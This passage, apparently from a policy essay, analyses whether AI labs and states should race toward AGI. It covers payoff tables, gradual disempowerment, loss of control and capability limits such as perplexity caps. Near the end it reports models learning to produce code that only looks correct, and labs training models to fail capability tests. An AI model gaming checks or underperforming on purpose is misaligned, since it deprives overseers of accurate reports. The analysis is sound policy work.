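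Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on the second premise in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They also co-wrote the triple-risk paper, so the two works are not independent. They accept that very advanced AI could dominate a rival that had only today's systems. But they argue that if progress comes in many small steps, a country at step 30 may be able to dominate only a rival still at step 15, and the rival is more likely to be at step 28.

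Rivals can stay close to the leading AI companies by stealing their technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put these companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five keeps out the best-resourced state hackers. Competitors can also train their models on a leading model's answers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that theft is likely but adds that thieves still need computing power to run what they steal. A country with far more chips than its rivals could therefore keep a lead even if they stole its secrets.

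*Against racing to AGI* objects that the rapid self-improvement expected to produce a decisive lead also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI. A country has an advantage only if it controls its AI, so faster improvement increases the potential advantage while making it less likely that any government will gain it.

These doubts would calm a race only if governments shared them. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same volume that stability depends more on what leaders believe about advanced AI than on what it can do. He adds that Chinese leaders might be content to copy the technology after the Americans build it, in which case attacking American laboratories would destroy what they hoped to copy.

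### Does racing pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use numbers to set out the case for racing and then revise it. The table shows what one country gets in each situation. They intend the order of the numbers to matter more than their size.

| | As supporters of racing see it | Counting the added dangers | Doubting that a lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
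| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Schelling's h is then greater than 1, and no amount of trust is enough to stop a government from racing. It races even if it is certain that its rival will not, so ambition explains its choice without any mutual fear.

The second column gives a race between two countries a lower value because both would share its dangers. Some of these dangers, such as a small group using an obedient AI to seize power, would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do what its owners intend. A race would also leave engineers less time to learn how to do this. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

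Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third column. This is true only in the sense that racing is not strictly dominant. If its rival holds back, a side gets 3 whether it races or waits, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing therefore never does worse than waiting and sometimes does better. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something lowers the value of racing alone or raises the value of restraint.

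They propose doing both, through deterrence and cooperation. If sanctions or the threat of sabotage cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, the payoffs become Schelling's original ones on a different scale. Each side should then hold back as long as it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are wary of relying on sabotage for long. As algorithms improve, developers will need fewer large data centres that an enemy could find. And if companies learn to keep hackers out, missiles would be the only threat left.

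Their other main argument is that a country which starts racing gives its rival a reason to do the same. They did not think the United States and China were in a true race in 2025, because governments were investing fairly little and many leading models were free to download. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found the evidence for a race weak in October 2026. Washington had allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which a country in a race for survival would be unlikely to do. But in September President Trump had declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Chinese officials could take as a sign that the United States was racing.

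The evidence of a race between companies is much better. Brundage noted in 2025 that outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Some of the change may reflect better testing methods, but he pointed out that companies were still releasing models with faults they could have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each written mutual reaction into their safety policies, stating that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

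In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. Once it arrives, advanced AI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Her argument depends on openness, since a fast, secret race would leave governments just as ignorant of their rivals' progress, with less time to learn about it. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and progress since then has made a long period of uncertainty look less likely.

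### Losing a little at a time

In 2023 Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would favour whoever handed the most work to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* repeats the argument in a section on the erosion of control. Companies that don't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do, and attempts at oversight only confirm that "the pace of commerce outstrips human comprehension". Armed forces face the same pressure, because one without AI would be no match for one with it. Both give up control gradually, through small, sensible decisions that each save some time or money.

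Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this into a theory of how people could lose influence over society as a whole. They expect that AI labour will be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and that companies that insist on strict oversight will become uncompetitive. States that rely on people for defence or economic planning would lose ground to states that rely on AI.

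They then explain why this would be hard to reverse. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. Many more governments could be in that position if AI did most of the work and most tax revenue came from its owners' profits. People might ask the state to share out the wealth, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

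The competitive part of the argument holds only if three things are true. AI must make decisions more cheaply or quickly than people without making them much worse. Customers, investors or rival states must reward the savings or speed. And there must be no law or agreement that can hold everyone to the slower pace.

The first of these is less certain than it sounds, because oversight also saves money. Suppose human review costs a company 1 per cent of its revenue each year but prevents a mistake that would cost 20 per cent once every ten years. The review saves an average of 2 per cent a year, so a company that keeps it should make more money in the long run. As AI improves, mistakes will become rarer and the review harder to justify, unless AI also takes on decisions in which a mistake costs more.

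*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI companies need investors, electricity and political permission, and a society in serious turmoil might stop providing these long before people had lost the ability to object.

In this process, the slower competitor falls behind gradually, not all at once as it might in a first strike. Imagine two companies of equal size. One grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other grows by 7 per cent because it keeps people in charge of its decisions. After 25 years the first is twice as big as the second. The slower company has lost a great deal, but it could have changed course in any of those years. Stock traders also lose a little each time they are slow, though their races last microseconds.

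Schelling's players would no longer feel pressure to attack first if each were sure that the other meant no harm, but a slower AI company can lose customers to a competitor even when it is sure the competitor means no harm.

### The case for a single logic

One could reply that a surprise attack, a race for superintelligence and ordinary competition follow the same logic and differ only in how quickly the losses come. In all three, each side would accept a slower pace if the others did, but none can slow down alone. Many small losses can also add up until a state is exposed. If its economy falls to half the size of its rival's, it may eventually be unable to defend itself, just as it would be within hours of a first strike.

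Rapid AI progress strengthens this reply. If growth became ten times faster, the gap that opened between the two companies over 25 years would open in two and a half. At some speed, steady competition between states turns into a race for a decisive lead, and a government that had planned to catch up later no longer can. Military planners might then consider sabotage while they still had the means.

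The reply is right that all these contests share a collective action problem, but that problem is much more general than Schelling's and also covers overfishing and advertising. Schelling added that fear of being attacked could itself be a reason to attack. A fishing crew hurrying to catch the last cod doesn't have that fear, and neither does a company replacing its managers with software.

The difference also affects the remedy. Schelling could suggest that one side make itself less threatening, because that would calm the other, but a company that gives up some of its AI to reassure its competitors will lose business to them. However, governments can impose the same rule on all competing companies, while rival states would have to agree on one.

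### Agreeing on a limit

Brundage wants companies and countries to agree on basic safety and security standards, let auditors check compliance, and penalize cheating, for example by cutting off the supply of advanced chips. One possible standard is a series of limits on how capable AI may become. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

Such a limit could remove much of the reward for rushing. Suppose one laboratory reaches the limit in March and another in June, and neither has adequate safeguards until September. The first laboratory's three-month lead is then worth very little, and its best way to get ahead is to finish the safeguards. A batch auction works in roughly the same way for stock traders, since those who arrive early must wait for the others.

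The laboratories would need a way to measure how capable an AI is. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that typically gives it a one in five chance has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score is better. The measure has some appeal because it gives a single number and models generally become more capable as they get better at prediction.

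But developers could easily get around a limit on perplexity. They first train a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. In this second stage, the model learns by trial and error which actions succeed. This can greatly improve its programming, for instance, without improving its predictions at all. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore put all its computing power into the second stage and build a much more capable model with the same perplexity. It could also give the model better tools, or run a thousand copies as a team.

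Gaming the limit in this way might make AI more dangerous as well as more capable. Brundage warned in 2025 that reinforcement learning can give AI the wrong incentives, and that some models had learned to produce code that only looked like a solution. A limit on perplexity alone would give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which had taught those models to do this.

A set of difficult practical tasks would be a better measure of what a model can do, but a laboratory could train its model to fail them. Computing power is harder to hide, because advanced chips come from a few factories and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for most of a company's or country's chip use, leaving only a small part unexplained. Even then, better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips, so the permitted amount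 of computing power would have to fall over time. An agreement between only two companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would leave both worried about Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories, unless they joined too or governments made them join.
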